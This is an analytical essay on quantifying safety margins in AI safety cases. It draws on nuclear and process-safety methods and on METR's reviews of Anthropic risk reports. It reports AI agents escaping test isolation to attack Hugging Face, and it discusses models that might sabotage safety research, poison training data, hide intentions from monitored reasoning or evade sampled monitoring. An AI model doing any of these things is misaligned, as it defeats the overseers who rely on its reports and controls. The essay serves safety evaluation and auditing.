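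Analysts can look for such distortions by changing the cautious assumptions and checking whether the ranking of risks changes. Saunders and Burns did this for fire risk at nuclear plants in *Characterizing Fire PRA Quantitative Models*. They varied assumptions in the standard guidance and measured the effect on the estimated frequency of core damage and on what contributed to it. An AI developer could similarly recalculate its risk using best estimates in place of cautious assumptions, even if it keeps the cautious version for its release decision.

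### When a surplus excuses a weakness

El-Shanawany compares conservatism in one part of a risk model to pushing down a lump in a carpet, which then comes up somewhere else. He worries most that analysts who have been cautious about every accident they modelled may believe the total is cautious enough to cover accidents they left out.

He thinks the historical record contradicts this belief. When he wrote, there had been at least three severe accidents in about 15,000 reactor-years, or one per 5,000, which he takes as a strong sign that the models may be missing important causes. He acknowledges that hazards depend on location and that reactor designs have improved. The NRC goes further, arguing that past accidents predict future ones only if all plants are effectively identical, which they are not.

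Better evidence comes from omissions that analysts later found. According to the NRC, early risk assessments relied on expert judgement for how often accidents would begin, and those estimates were higher than later statistics supported. But a French study first showed in 1990 that the risk of core damage while a reactor is shut down or at low power can, under some conditions, be comparable to the risk at full power, so leaving it out could halve the estimated total. The analysts had not chosen their high accident frequencies to make up for this omission, so any compensation was luck.

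Even when a surplus offsets a weakness, the developer can lose that offset by improving its safeguards. In a hypothetical example, the threshold is 0.1 units of harm a year and the model has two routes to harm.

| | Estimated harm | True harm |
|---|---|---|
| Route A | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Route B | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Total | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Total after new safeguards cut route A by 80% | 0.06 | 0.11 |

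At first, the total estimate is conservative, and the developer correctly decides not to release the model. The developer then adds safeguards to the route that looks worse. These remove most of the overestimate along with the harm, so the estimate falls below the threshold with an apparent margin of 1.7, while the true risk stays above the threshold.

The British nuclear guide *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* allows caution in one place to offset its absence in another. It requires the analysis to be conservative overall, not in every element, and warns that over-conservatism "can be the enemy of safety". This rule is sensible when the analyst has estimated both the surplus and the shortfall and they affect the same route. An AI developer could reasonably argue that its red team's extra skill makes up for a shorter test, but not for a set of test requests that omits a whole method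 of attack, because the red team never tries to get help with that method.

### Common-cause failure

The barriers in El-Shanawany's example fail independently, so the example leaves out common-cause failures. Rausand and Lundteigen explain in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that such failures can undo the benefit of backups. The nuclear industry has modelled them since the 1970s, and Mosleh, Fleming and colleagues (1989) set out methods for doing so in *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies*.

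In 2011, a single tsunami cut off cooling at three reactors at Fukushima Dai-ichi, damaging all three. One estimate that the NRC discusses still counts them as three independent accidents in 1,900 reactor-years of similar plants, or about one per 630 reactor-years. Counting them as one event lowers the estimate to one per 1,900, but it also means accepting that whatever damages one reactor at a site may damage its neighbours.

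Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, attribute common-cause failures to a shared cause and a coupling mechanism that exposes several components to it. For example, the shared cause could be a bug, and the coupling mechanism could be the installation of the same software in two controllers. Engineers can fix the bug if they know about it. If they don't, they can still weaken the coupling by using different software in each controller.

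The beta-factor model is a simple way to calculate the effect. It assumes that a fraction β of each layer's failures come from a shared cause that defeats every layer, and that the rest are independent. If each of two layers fails with probability Q, the chance that both fail is:

P = βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

The first term is the chance of a shared failure, and the second is the chance that both layers fail separately. With Q at 1% and β at one tenth, the first term is 0.1% and the second is about 0.008%, for a total of about 0.11%.

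| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Chance that both layers fail | Improvement over one layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 100 times |
| 1% | 0.02% | 50 times |
| 10% | 0.11% | 9 times |
| 50% | 0.50% | 2 times |
| 100% | 1% | none |

A developer that assumed independence when β was 10% would underestimate the chance of joint failure by a factor of 11. Adding a third layer with the same weakness would lower that chance only from 0.108% to 0.100%, because the shared term stays the same. If the three layers were independent, the chance would be one in a million.

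The model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause always defeats every layer, and engineers have developed more detailed versions for systems with many components. Engineers also have to estimate β. Assessors who follow IEC 61508, an international safety standard, do this with a checklist about how a system was designed, built and operated. A checklist for refusal training and classifiers would need different questions, and someone would have to check the answers against real failures.

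Attackers create a further problem because they deliberately look for shared weaknesses. If an attacker tries 1,000 independent methods on the two layers in the table, the chance that at least one method defeats both is about 10% when the layers fail independently, and about 66% when a tenth of failures are shared.

### Layer-of-protection analysis

The process industry, which includes chemical plants and refineries, has strict rules about which protections an analyst may count. Layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA) starts with how often something goes wrong, such as a valve sticking open. The analyst multiplies that frequency by the chance that each protection fails when needed, then compares the result with a target, according to HSL (2016), a British government laboratory. The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS) writes in its *Overview of Conditional Modifiers* that the method uses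 "conservative rules for making and combining these estimates".

Under LOPA's most important rule, an analyst normally credits a protection only if it is independent of the other layers and of the event that started the problem. Primatech, a process-safety consultancy, also requires a layer to be effective and auditable, and notes that the same safeguard may count in one scenario and not in another. CCPS includes access security and management of change among a layer's core attributes, so a good test result alone does not qualify a protection as a layer.

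Suppose a fuel tank would overfill once in ten years without protection. An alarm that prompts an operator fails one time in ten, and an automatic shut-off fails one time in a hundred.

| What the protections depend on | Layers credited | Estimated overfills per year |
|---|---|---|
| Separate level gauges | alarm and shut-off | 1 in 10,000 |
| The same gauge | shut-off only | 1 in 1,000 |
| The same gauge, whose failure starts the overfill | neither | 1 in 10 |

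The equipment could perform equally well in routine tests in all three cases, so analysts have to trace the connections to notice the difference, and they do make mistakes. HSE's *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses* examined studies of tank overfill after the explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England. Reviews of the industry's studies found, among other problems, that analysts had treated dependencies between the initial fault and the protections inconsistently.

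### Applying the rules to AI safeguards

Many AI safeguards would not qualify as separate layers under these rules, at least without more evidence.

| Protections | What they may share | Possible joint failure |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training and a classifier | the same base model | both misread the same disguised request |
| Refusal training and a classifier | the same examples of jailbreaks | an attack missing from the examples is new to both |
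| Classifiers and account bans | the classifiers' records | a request the classifiers miss does not count towards a ban |
| Any safeguards tested together | the same red team | the developer overestimates all of them |

The safeguards that Clymer and colleagues describe depend on each other in two ways. First, the hypothetical developer bans accounts after repeated suspicious requests, but it relies on its classifiers to detect and log those requests. Second, it adds newly found jailbreaks to the training data for both the assistant and the classifiers. This improves both, but both remain weak against any kind of attack that never enters the data. The developer also collects jailbreaks from the internet, a bounty and black markets, which reduces its dependence on what its classifiers catch.

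Sharing a red team can make the developer overestimate two safeguards at once, though it doesn't make the safeguards themselves fail together. If the testers don't know a technique that works against both the classifiers and the refusal training, they will overestimate both. Using a separate team for each would not solve this if both teams had learned the same methods. As with correlated inputs, the two estimates would then provide less protection than two independent ones.

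Which safeguards count also depends on the scenario. Classifiers, refusal training and bans may all help against a novice using the public service. None of them is reliable against someone who steals the model's weights, which leaves only security. If a user is exempt from the classifiers, the developer relies mainly on how well it vetted that person. A list of five protections may therefore contain only one that applies to a given attack.

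Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) requires each protective layer to be independent of the initial fault, which is hardest to achieve when the fault is in the model itself. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that it was using Claude Opus 4.6 widely in model training, security and deployment safeguards, with and without human operators. If the model had a hidden tendency to undermine its developer, it could affect work on the protections meant to contain it. Anthropic's low rating for this risk may be right, but a LOPA analyst would not give those protections full credit without evidence that the model could not weaken them.

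### Isolation during tests

Developers also depend on isolation when they test dangerous capabilities, and in 2026 it failed at more than one company. METR's August 2026 investigation found that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation in July. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. Anthropic's models reached real organisations during evaluations in which they had internet access by mistake.

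In both cases, a developer had assumed that the test was isolated, even though the isolation could fail. One error in a test environment can affect every run that uses it, so thousands of runs without a known incident are not thousands of independent checks. Companies that hire the same outside tester can share this weakness, because one mistake by the tester could expose all their models.

### What dependent layers are still worth

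LOPA's strict rule can also make a system look more dangerous than it is. *Dependent, independent, and pseudo-independent protection layers in risk analysis* argues that assuming independence may be too optimistic, but that ignoring a dependent layer's partial protection is pessimistic. In the beta-factor example, where two layers share a tenth of their failures, an analyst who refused to credit the second layer would report a 1% chance of failure when the true figure was 0.11%.

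A developer can claim some protection without knowing how the layers depend on each other. An attack has to defeat every layer, so it can't be more likely to get through than to defeat the strongest one. If refusal training fails against 10% of attacks and the classifier against 5%, no more than 5% can get past both. This limit holds as long as adding one layer does not weaken another and the 5% is correct for the attacks that matter.

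The developer can often do better by testing the layers together. Suppose it runs 1,000 attacks, of which 100 get past refusal training and 50 get past the classifier. If the layers failed independently, the developer would expect five to get past both. If 15 do, the joint failure rate is 1.5%, which is three times the expected rate but less than a third of the classifier's rate alone. The developer can use the 1.5% directly, without estimating β.

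In their main evaluation, Clymer and colleagues test all the safeguards together except account bans. The test also partly captures how bans depend on classifiers, because a red-teamer who avoids detection gets no time penalty. Testing each safeguard separately and adding up the delays would have counted the delay from bans even for attacks that never trigger them.

Dependent layers can also give the developer early warning of new attacks. If an attack gets past refusal training but the classifier blocks and records it, the developer can fix the refusal training while the classifier keeps blocking the attack. With only one layer, the first sign of a new attack might be a harmful answer. The developer gets no such early warning if a jailbreak defeats both layers from the start.

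A joint test doesn't show how much each layer contributed. A developer that records 50 hours of delay with every safeguard running can't tell whether 45 hours or 5 would remain if the classifiers failed. To find out, it has to repeat the test with the classifiers switched off.

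## How does doubt about the argument limit the margin?

A joint test of every safeguard gives the right margin only if the rest of the safety case is sound. If the developer has left out a method of attack, chosen the wrong risk model or made an arithmetic mistake, the true risk can exceed the estimate by far more than the cautious inputs allow for.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert who calculates the probability of a catastrophe is really giving its probability if the expert's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

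P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a developer calculates a risk of one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the risk is 1 in 1,000. The case where the argument is sound contributes 0.99 in a million to the overall risk, and the case where it is flawed contributes 10 in a million. The total is about 11 in a million, and more than nine-tenths of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

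The table shows what this does to a safety margin if the threshold is 20 in a million. All risks are per million.

| Case | Risk if the argument is sound | Chance of a flaw | Risk if it is flawed | Total risk | Threshold ÷ total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 1% | 1,000 | 11 | 1.8 |
| The calculated risk includes tenfold caution | 0.1 | 1% | 1,000 | 10.1 | 2.0 |
| A flaw is ten times less likely | 1 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 2 | 10 |
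| A flaw would do a tenth of the harm | 1 | 1% | 100 | 2 | 10 |

The developer would claim a margin of 20 if it had no doubt about the argument, or 200 if its calculation also included tenfold caution. With the doubt, that caution raises the margin only from 1.8 to 2.0. It could help more if it happened to make up for the flaw, but the developer can't count on that without knowing what the flaw is. Doubt about the argument also limits what compounding cautious inputs can achieve. Setting three independent inputs at their 95th percentiles leaves a 1 in 460 chance that the estimate is too low, but a 1% chance that the risk model is wrong is more than four times as large.

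Ord and colleagues accept that, in general, a flawed argument could just as easily overstate the risk as understate it, but they argue that when the calculated risk is extremely low, almost any other value is higher. Correcting for possible flaws hardly matters for a risk of 10%, but it matters a great deal for a threshold such as one in ten million per year, which Buhl and colleagues gave as an example. To meet that threshold when a flawed argument would mean a risk of 1 in 1,000, the chance of a flaw has to be below 1 in 10,000, even if the calculated risk is zero.

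Few arguments are that reliable. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. Retractions give only a lower bound on serious flaws. They suggest looking separately for errors in the theory, the model and the calculations. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, for example, the designers understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction, so the explosion was 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8.

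A safety report for a particle collider shows how small chances of error add up over a long argument. Physicists used an argument of about 30 steps to put the chance that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider would destroy the Earth below 2 in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed. The argument was in fact flawed, because it treated the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety without allowing for the fact that nobody would be alive to observe the Earth's destruction. Two researchers noticed this after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate was even lower, below one in a trillion, so the report's conclusion held despite the flaw.

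AI developers have already found such gaps. Anthropic, for example, overlooked in its safety argument that its classifiers did not run on its contractors' conversations.

A developer can also reduce the harm a flaw in the argument would do by keeping safeguards running even when it believes its model can't help attackers. Without them, it would have no protection if the model turned out to be capable. The last row of the table shows how much safeguards can lower the risk in that case.

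### A worst case for doubt

It is often hard to say how large the risk would be if the argument were wrong. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, avoid the question by assuming the worst. An expert claims that a system's probability of failure, each time someone calls on it, is no higher than p, and has doubt x about the claim. The most pessimistic belief consistent with this is that the probability is exactly p if the claim is true and 1 if it is false. The chance of failure is then at most:

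x + (1 − x)p

With 1% doubt about a claim that the risk is one in a million, the worst-case risk is just over 1 in 100, compared with 11 in a million in the earlier example. The difference comes entirely from the risk assumed if the claim is false.

The bound shows why a developer should not enter an expert's claim directly into a risk estimate. Suppose experts are 95% confident that a classifier misses no more than 1% of harmful requests. A developer that uses 1% ignores the 5% chance that the miss rate is higher. In the worst case, the classifier misses every harmful request if the claim is false, and the expected miss rate is 5.95%, about six times the developer's figure.

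A stronger claim barely lowers the worst-case failure probability, which can never be less than the expert's doubt about the claim. To be sure that the failure probability is below 1 in 1,000, an expert would need to be 99.91% confident that it is below 1 in 10,000. Bishop and colleagues consider this bound too conservative to be useful when an expert relies only on prior beliefs.

They developed it partly because of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain. The reactor's software protection system was supposed to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant found that one failure in 1,000 demands would be enough, partly because the simpler backup system could support a stronger claim. Regulators accepted the weaker figure for the software, and later tests supported it with high confidence. Nobody had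 specified how confident the regulators needed to be, or what to do about the remaining doubt.

Successful tests quickly lower the bound. Suppose an expert is 99% confident that a system fails on no more than 0.5 in 1,000 demands. Before any tests, the worst-case failure rate is about 10.5 in 1,000. After only 50 demands without a failure, it is 0.57 in 1,000, because a system that usually failed would probably have failed by then. More tests can't bring the bound below 0.5 in 1,000 unless the expert also allowed some chance that the system had no faults.

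AI developers would struggle to apply this result to misuse. The tests have to represent real use, but attackers look for whatever the tests missed. Developers would also find it hard to argue that their safeguards might be faultless, because AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested.

Patching a jailbreak also complicates the count of failed attacks. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites a 1997 result that it is more conservative to keep both the jailbreak and the earlier failed attacks in the count, and to assume that the patch did not change the system's reliability, than to start a new count. This holds even though a developer that starts a new count gives up credit for the attacks that failed before the patch.

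### Confidence in a cyber safety case

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), Barrett, Fox and colleagues tried to calculate how much confidence a safety case for an AI model deserves. They started from the cyber inability template of Goemans and colleagues and applied Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. An assessor first checks the logic of the case, then looks for defeaters, and only then assigns probabilities. The method's manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), includes a pattern that keeps chance in the world and doubt about the argument in separate branches.

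Barrett and colleagues expanded the template's claim that the model poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. In their hypothetical version, the developer can detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days. This requires three steps in sequence. Each step has its own evidence and a supporting claim about that evidence, such as that a shutdown drill resembled real conditions. The seventh component is the claim that there is no delay between the steps.

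| Claim | Confidence from the evidence | Confidence in the supporting claim | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects all novel attacks within a day | 60% | 80% | 48% |
| The developer updates the safety case within five days | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| The developer takes the model offline within a day | 80% | 70% | 56% |
| The steps follow each other without delay | – | 80% | 80% |

Barrett and colleagues chose these numbers for illustration and combined them in two ways. The product method multiplies all seven probabilities, which gives 17%. The sum-of-doubts method subtracts the total of the doubts from 100%. The doubts here add up to 150%, so the result is negative and counts as zero.

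Barrett and colleagues calculated that an assessor equally confident in all seven components would need about 99.3% confidence in each to reach 95% overall, by either method. They think this would be extremely hard to achieve, and the fragment is only a small part of a full safety case.

### A panel of language models

An assessor also needs a source for the probabilities. Barrett and colleagues tried a Delphi panel, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. Instead of human experts, they used 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI language model, in 40 roles such as economist or policy analyst. The panel had up to five rounds and stopped early if the standard deviation of its estimates fell below 10 percentage points. In calculating the final figure, the researchers gave more weight to panel members whose answers changed little between rounds.

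The researchers checked the panel on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus about events after the model's training data ended. The panel gave less extreme probabilities than the site's human forecasters and was better calibrated, meaning its probabilities were closer to how often the events happened. Good calibration is not enough for a safety case, though, because a forecaster who gives every question the same average probability can be well calibrated without being able to tell a sound claim from a weak one.

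The panel then estimated the chance that each of the template's eight defeaters would hold. It put seven between 62% and 73%, including the possibility that evaluators under pressure might choose biased tasks. It put the eighth, that a model schemes to get round further training, at 19%. If the defeaters were independent, the chance that none of them held would be about 1 in 3,700. This figure is a poor guide to a finished safety case, because Barrett and colleagues expect developers to deal with most of these defeaters first.

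When they ran the panel ten times, the standard deviation for each defeater was between 4 and 7 points. They regard this consistency as an advantage because others can reproduce the figures. But close agreement doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, as with the simulated experts that Lorenz and Fritz tested.

### Why the required confidence is so high

The main reason for the 99.3% is that the conclusion depends on every component being true, so each extra component adds another way for the argument to fail.

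| Components | Confidence needed in each for 95% overall | Overall if each is 99%, by product | Overall if each is 99%, by sum of doubts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 99.3% | 93% | 93% |
| 20 | 99.7% | 82% | 80% |
| 50 | 99.9% | 61% | 50% |
| 100 | 99.95% | 37% | 0% |

Overall confidence also depends on whether the claims are independent. If the seven claims were always either all true or all false, 95% confidence in each would be enough for 95% overall. Barrett and colleagues note that their claims probably are related, since the same team and budget may support monitoring, revision and shutdown. An argument that depends on every claim is more likely to hold if the claims tend to be true together, so dependence has the opposite effect here from the one it has on layers of safeguards.

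Barrett and colleagues write that the sum-of-doubts method also assumes independence, but its lower bound holds however the claims are related, like the guaranteed minimum for several cautious inputs. An assessor can therefore use the bound without knowing how the claims depend on each other.

With both methods, if a developer splits a vague claim into five precise ones and admits a little doubt about each, its calculated confidence may fall even though the argument has improved. Bloomfield and Rushby allow assessors to adjust the result by hand, but Barrett and colleagues object that such adjustments are subjective and make cases harder to compare.

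A developer can avoid some of this problem if its conclusion doesn't need every cautious factor. Suppose it claims five factors of 2, for a total of 32, but needs only a factor of 8, which any three of the five would provide. If each factor has an independent 90% chance of being real, and adds nothing to the margin if it isn't, there is a 59% chance that all five are real and the margin is 32, but a 99% chance that at least three are real and the margin is at least 8. The advantage of claiming only 8 disappears if one mistake, such as a wrong view of who the attackers are, removes several factors at once.

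### Arguments with several legs

A developer can also support one claim with separate lines of evidence, so that each reduces the doubt left by the others. Safety engineers call this a multi-legged argument. Physicists used one to argue that the Large Hadron Collider was safe. They first argued that any black holes it made would quickly decay. If that was wrong, the black holes would probably be unable to lose their electric charge, which would also make them harmless. If that was wrong too, cosmic rays would already have created similar black holes in dense stars, and the stars would have been destroyed, but astronomers can still see them.

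Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, warn against claiming 99% confidence from two argument legs that each justify 90%, because legs are rarely independent. They modelled a software system with one leg based on testing and another on a formal proof that the software matches its specification. In a reasonably plausible example, adding the second leg reduced the doubt to a third of its original level, whereas independent legs at 90% would have reduced it to a tenth.

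They also found that a completely successful second leg can lower confidence. In an invented example of this, 900 of 1,000 systems have a correct specification. Of these, 45 have no faults, 765 are safe but have minor faults, and 90 are unsafe. The other 100 have a wrong specification, and 20 of them are unsafe. With a correct specification, testing catches every unsafe system and verification catches every fault. With a wrong one, every system passes verification, as they assume, and also passes testing, because the testers judge results by the same specification.

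| Systems remaining | Correct specification | Wrong specification | Share unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 900 (90 unsafe) | 100 (20 unsafe) | 11% |
| After passing the tests | 810 (none unsafe) | 100 (20 unsafe) | 2.2% |
| After also passing verification | 45 (none unsafe) | 100 (20 unsafe) | 13.8% |

In an example from Littlewood and Wright, a system that passes the tests is 97.8% likely to be safe, but the probability falls to 86.2% if it then passes verification. Faultless software is so rare that passing verification more often means the specification is wrong than that the software is faultless, and a wrong specification also makes the test results less reliable. Littlewood and Wright do not say how often this happens when experts judge real systems.

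In a case for an AI model, a shared description of the threat could serve as the specification. If a developer uses the same list of harmful requests to test its safeguards and to brief outside reviewers, an incomplete list could lead to good results from both the tests and the reviews. Perfect results are then a reason to check the list, especially if experienced testers expected to find at least a few failures.

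Other researchers have found the same effect in repeated evidence. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) shows that even a small chance of a systemic failure makes very high confidence hard to reach, and that unanimous results can eventually reduce confidence. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that a long run of successful tests can also undermine confidence if the tests may be correlated, unless the assessor believes the software might be perfect.

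### Are numbers for confidence worth having?

Many safety engineers doubt that anyone can measure confidence in an argument. In a review for NASA, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) wrote that they knew of little evidence that any of the proposed methods would give trustworthy results in practice. Supporters usually presented an example with a plausible answer instead of running an experiment or checking the method against past cases. According to Barrett and colleagues, the review also found that the methods could produce implausible results. Barrett and colleagues also cite later interviews in which 13 of 19 practitioners viewed numerical methods negatively and only one viewed them positively.

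Bloomfield and Rushby reply that these criticisms should not apply to their method, because assessors use it only on arguments they have already judged sound and because its calculations are conservative. Barrett and colleagues list confirming this as future work. A conservative result can also be uninformative, since zero can describe both a hopeless argument and a long, careful one.

The better defence is that the numbers are useful for comparison. NCC Group (2024), which owns Bloomfield's consultancy, states in its slides that the purpose is to "explore assessments and tradeoffs, not deliver verdict". In the cyber example, one doubt is whether monitoring would notice a new attack, and another is whether managers would actually shut the model down. Barrett and colleagues suppose that resolving the doubt about monitoring would raise confidence in its evidence from 60% to 85%, which would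 raise overall confidence from 17% to 25%. They suppose that resolving the doubt about shutdown would raise confidence in that evidence from 80% to 90%, which would raise overall confidence only to 20%. Neither total would justify a release, but the comparison suggests that the developer should work on monitoring first.

That ranking depends on the assumed improvements, so an assessor should check whether it holds for other plausible values. If resolving the doubt about monitoring raised confidence in its evidence to only 65%, it would be better to start with shutdown.

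## How can a stacked margin be audited?

An auditor can check a stacked margin without putting a confidence figure on the whole safety case. The auditor needs to know every factor behind the margin, the evidence for each, and have enough access to recalculate the total. The procedure below is a synthesis, not an established standard, though most of its steps have a precedent.

| Step | What the auditor does | Basis |
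|---|---|---|
| 1. List the factors | records each factor's unit, direction, evidence and expiry date | the EU Code asks for details of margins and the conditions under which they fail; unit and direction are additions |
| 2. Remove double counting | merges factors that answer the same doubt | synthesis |
| 3. Use best estimates | replaces every cautious value and recalculates | best-estimate analysis of nuclear plants |
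| 4. Drop one factor at a time | checks whether the conclusion depends on any single factor | sensitivity tests in fire risk analysis, adapted to a stack |
| 5. Run an end-to-end trial | tests all the safeguards together | the main evaluation in the uplift model |
| 6. Search for defeaters | asks outsiders to find what the case left out | Assurance 2.0 and outside reviews of Anthropic's reports |
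| 7. Check past estimates | compares earlier figures with what happened | outside reviewers' requests for testable predictions, extended to margins |

The auditor first has to record each factor's direction, because a value can be cautious for one limit but not for another. A factor's expiry can be a calendar date or an event, such as a change to a classifier.

The fourth step shows which evidence is essential to the conclusion. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR similarly asks Anthropic to spell out which evidence is critical, meaning that the conclusion would change if that evidence were wrong.

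In the last step, the auditor can compare the developer's predictions with outcomes that can be observed within months, such as how long a safeguard lasts, how much traffic a classifier covers and how capable the developer's next model is. The auditor can seldom do this for a predicted catastrophe rate, because catastrophes are too rare.

### The procedure applied to the uplift example

In the worked example of the uplift model, the developer calculates an uplift of 0.054 units of harm a year. The threshold is 0.1, so the margin is a factor of 1.9. Suppose the developer also claims that the true margin is larger because three of the inputs are conservative. An auditor might draw up the following list. All the new figures in it are invented for illustration.

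| Factor | Developer's value | Best estimate | Cautious direction | Evidence | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 10 | 5 | higher | expert panel | after a year |
| Time the safeguards add to an attack | 100% | 150% | lower | red-team tests, compared with a trial of novices | when a safeguard changes or someone publishes a universal jailbreak |
| Monthly chance of success without AI | 0.2% | 0.15% | lower | expert panel | when other tools improve |

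One mistake is already visible in the list. The developer raised the assumed chance of success without AI as a precaution, but a higher value lowers the uplift, so this factor makes the estimate less cautious.

The developer also gives two reasons why the safeguards should delay real attackers by more than the 100% it credits. Its red-teamers are more skilled than novices, and they receive grades that tell them whether an answer is right. The trial of novices, who received no grades, already measured the combined effect of these two differences. The auditor therefore treats them as one factor, which is already included in the best estimate of 150%.

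With an average effort of 2.7 months per attempt and a monthly success rate of 0.8% for the unprotected model, the uplift is:

2.7 × (attempts with the model × 0.8% / (1 + added time) − attempts without it × chance without AI)

| Step | Change | Uplift | Threshold ÷ uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's claim | none | 0.054 | 1.9 |
| Correct the direction | chance without AI is 0.15% | 0.068 | 1.5 |
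| Use best estimates | 5 attempts, 150% added time | 0.023 | 4.4 |
| Drop the caution about attempts | 10 attempts, 150% added time | 0.046 | 2.2 |
| Drop the caution about delay | 5 attempts, 100% added time | 0.034 | 3.0 |
| Run an end-to-end trial | 5 attempts, 60% added time | 0.047 | 2.1 |
| Add a defeater | the model attracts 3 more attempts a year | 0.088 | 1.1 |
| Check past estimates | added time falls by a third after release, to 40% | 0.103 | 0.97 |

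The last three rows are cumulative. In the end-to-end trial, attackers who avoid the classifiers also avoid the account bans, so the safeguards together add less delay than the developer calculated from separate tests. An outside challenger then points out that some people may attempt an attack only because the model exists. Finally, the developer's records show that the delay fell by a third after earlier releases as jailbreaks spread.

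None of these corrections changes the margin by much more than a factor of 2, but together they remove a margin of 4.4. Dropping one factor at a time did not reveal the problem because those two rows cover only cases as bad as the developer's cautious values, and the trial found a delay shorter than the cautious value. An auditor who stopped after the fourth step would have reported a margin of at least 2.2.

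### What METR could see

METR has reviewed three of Anthropic's risk arguments. These reviews don't follow the whole procedure, but they show how much an outsider can check with a developer's cooperation.

| Review | Subject | Nonpublic material | Agreed with the rating? |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | unredacted report, internal review, test samples, answers from staff | yes |
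| March 2026 | sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | unredacted report, draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | yes |
| May 2026 | automated research by Opus 4.6 or weaker models | supplement on a staff survey and internal monitoring | yes, but only with the help of outside evidence |

Anthropic defines sabotage risk as the risk that a misaligned model's autonomous actions contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. For the first review, METR asked Anthropic to complete an "assurance checklist" of assumptions the argument depended on. One was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a relevant capability. Another was that METR knew of every special tool or technique that could make the model more capable.

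The checklist led Anthropic to revise parts of its report. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure might teach a model to leave bad intentions out of its reasoning, which would make monitoring less protective. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible.

METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers, but managed to interview only one. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much the computing behind its models had grown, which helped to show that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than its predecessor. A reader can therefore give the checklist more weight than an unsupported promise, but less than a measurement METR made itself.

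An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published version lists three significant and nine minor. Anthropic fixed many of the problems between the two versions. Because both counts were published, readers can see that the first draft of the safety argument was weaker, which they could not have learned from the final report.

### One assessment behind several findings

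METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. Anthropic had examined eight pathways to sabotage and concluded that each contributed little risk, but the review found significant problems in its reasoning on three of them: holding back effort on safety research, poisoning the training data of later models, and distorting decisions in major governments.

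The three pathways all relied on Anthropic's alignment assessment, a set of tests and investigations for dangerous goals, which METR did not consider sensitive enough to give strong assurance. Anthropic generated many test scenarios afresh to make them harder to recognise, but the reviewers still expected models to notice that the scenarios were artificial. An auditor who counted the eight pathways as eight separate findings would miss that removing the alignment assessment weakens three of them at once.

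The review also describes an error that happened to be on the cautious side. Anthropic had tested whether Opus 4.6 could complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention, but told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than reported. This made the reviewers slightly less worried about the model's skill, but slightly more worried that other experiments contained undetected mistakes. They were right not to count the overestimate simply as extra margin, since another mistake could lead to an underestimate.

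Monitoring coverage was another weak factor. The reviewers recommended that Anthropic expand its monitoring of Claude Code, its coding tool, from 10% to nearly 100%. If the monitor checked a random 10% of sessions and caught all misbehavior in them, a model that misbehaved in ten separate sessions would still have a 35% chance of going undetected.

METR says it would have been less confident in the rating if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That is useful evidence about the model, but Anthropic did not have it on release day. An auditor should therefore date each piece of evidence and recalculate the margin using only what the developer knew when it made the decision.

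### A survey with a missing answer

For automated research, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains why this survey could establish little. The key question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. The result would therefore have been the same whether all 16 people put the chance at 40% or at zero.

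Of the five people who at first gave a less reassuring answer, three thought the replacement was likely and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But METR found that one of them had never directly answered the question, and that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no.

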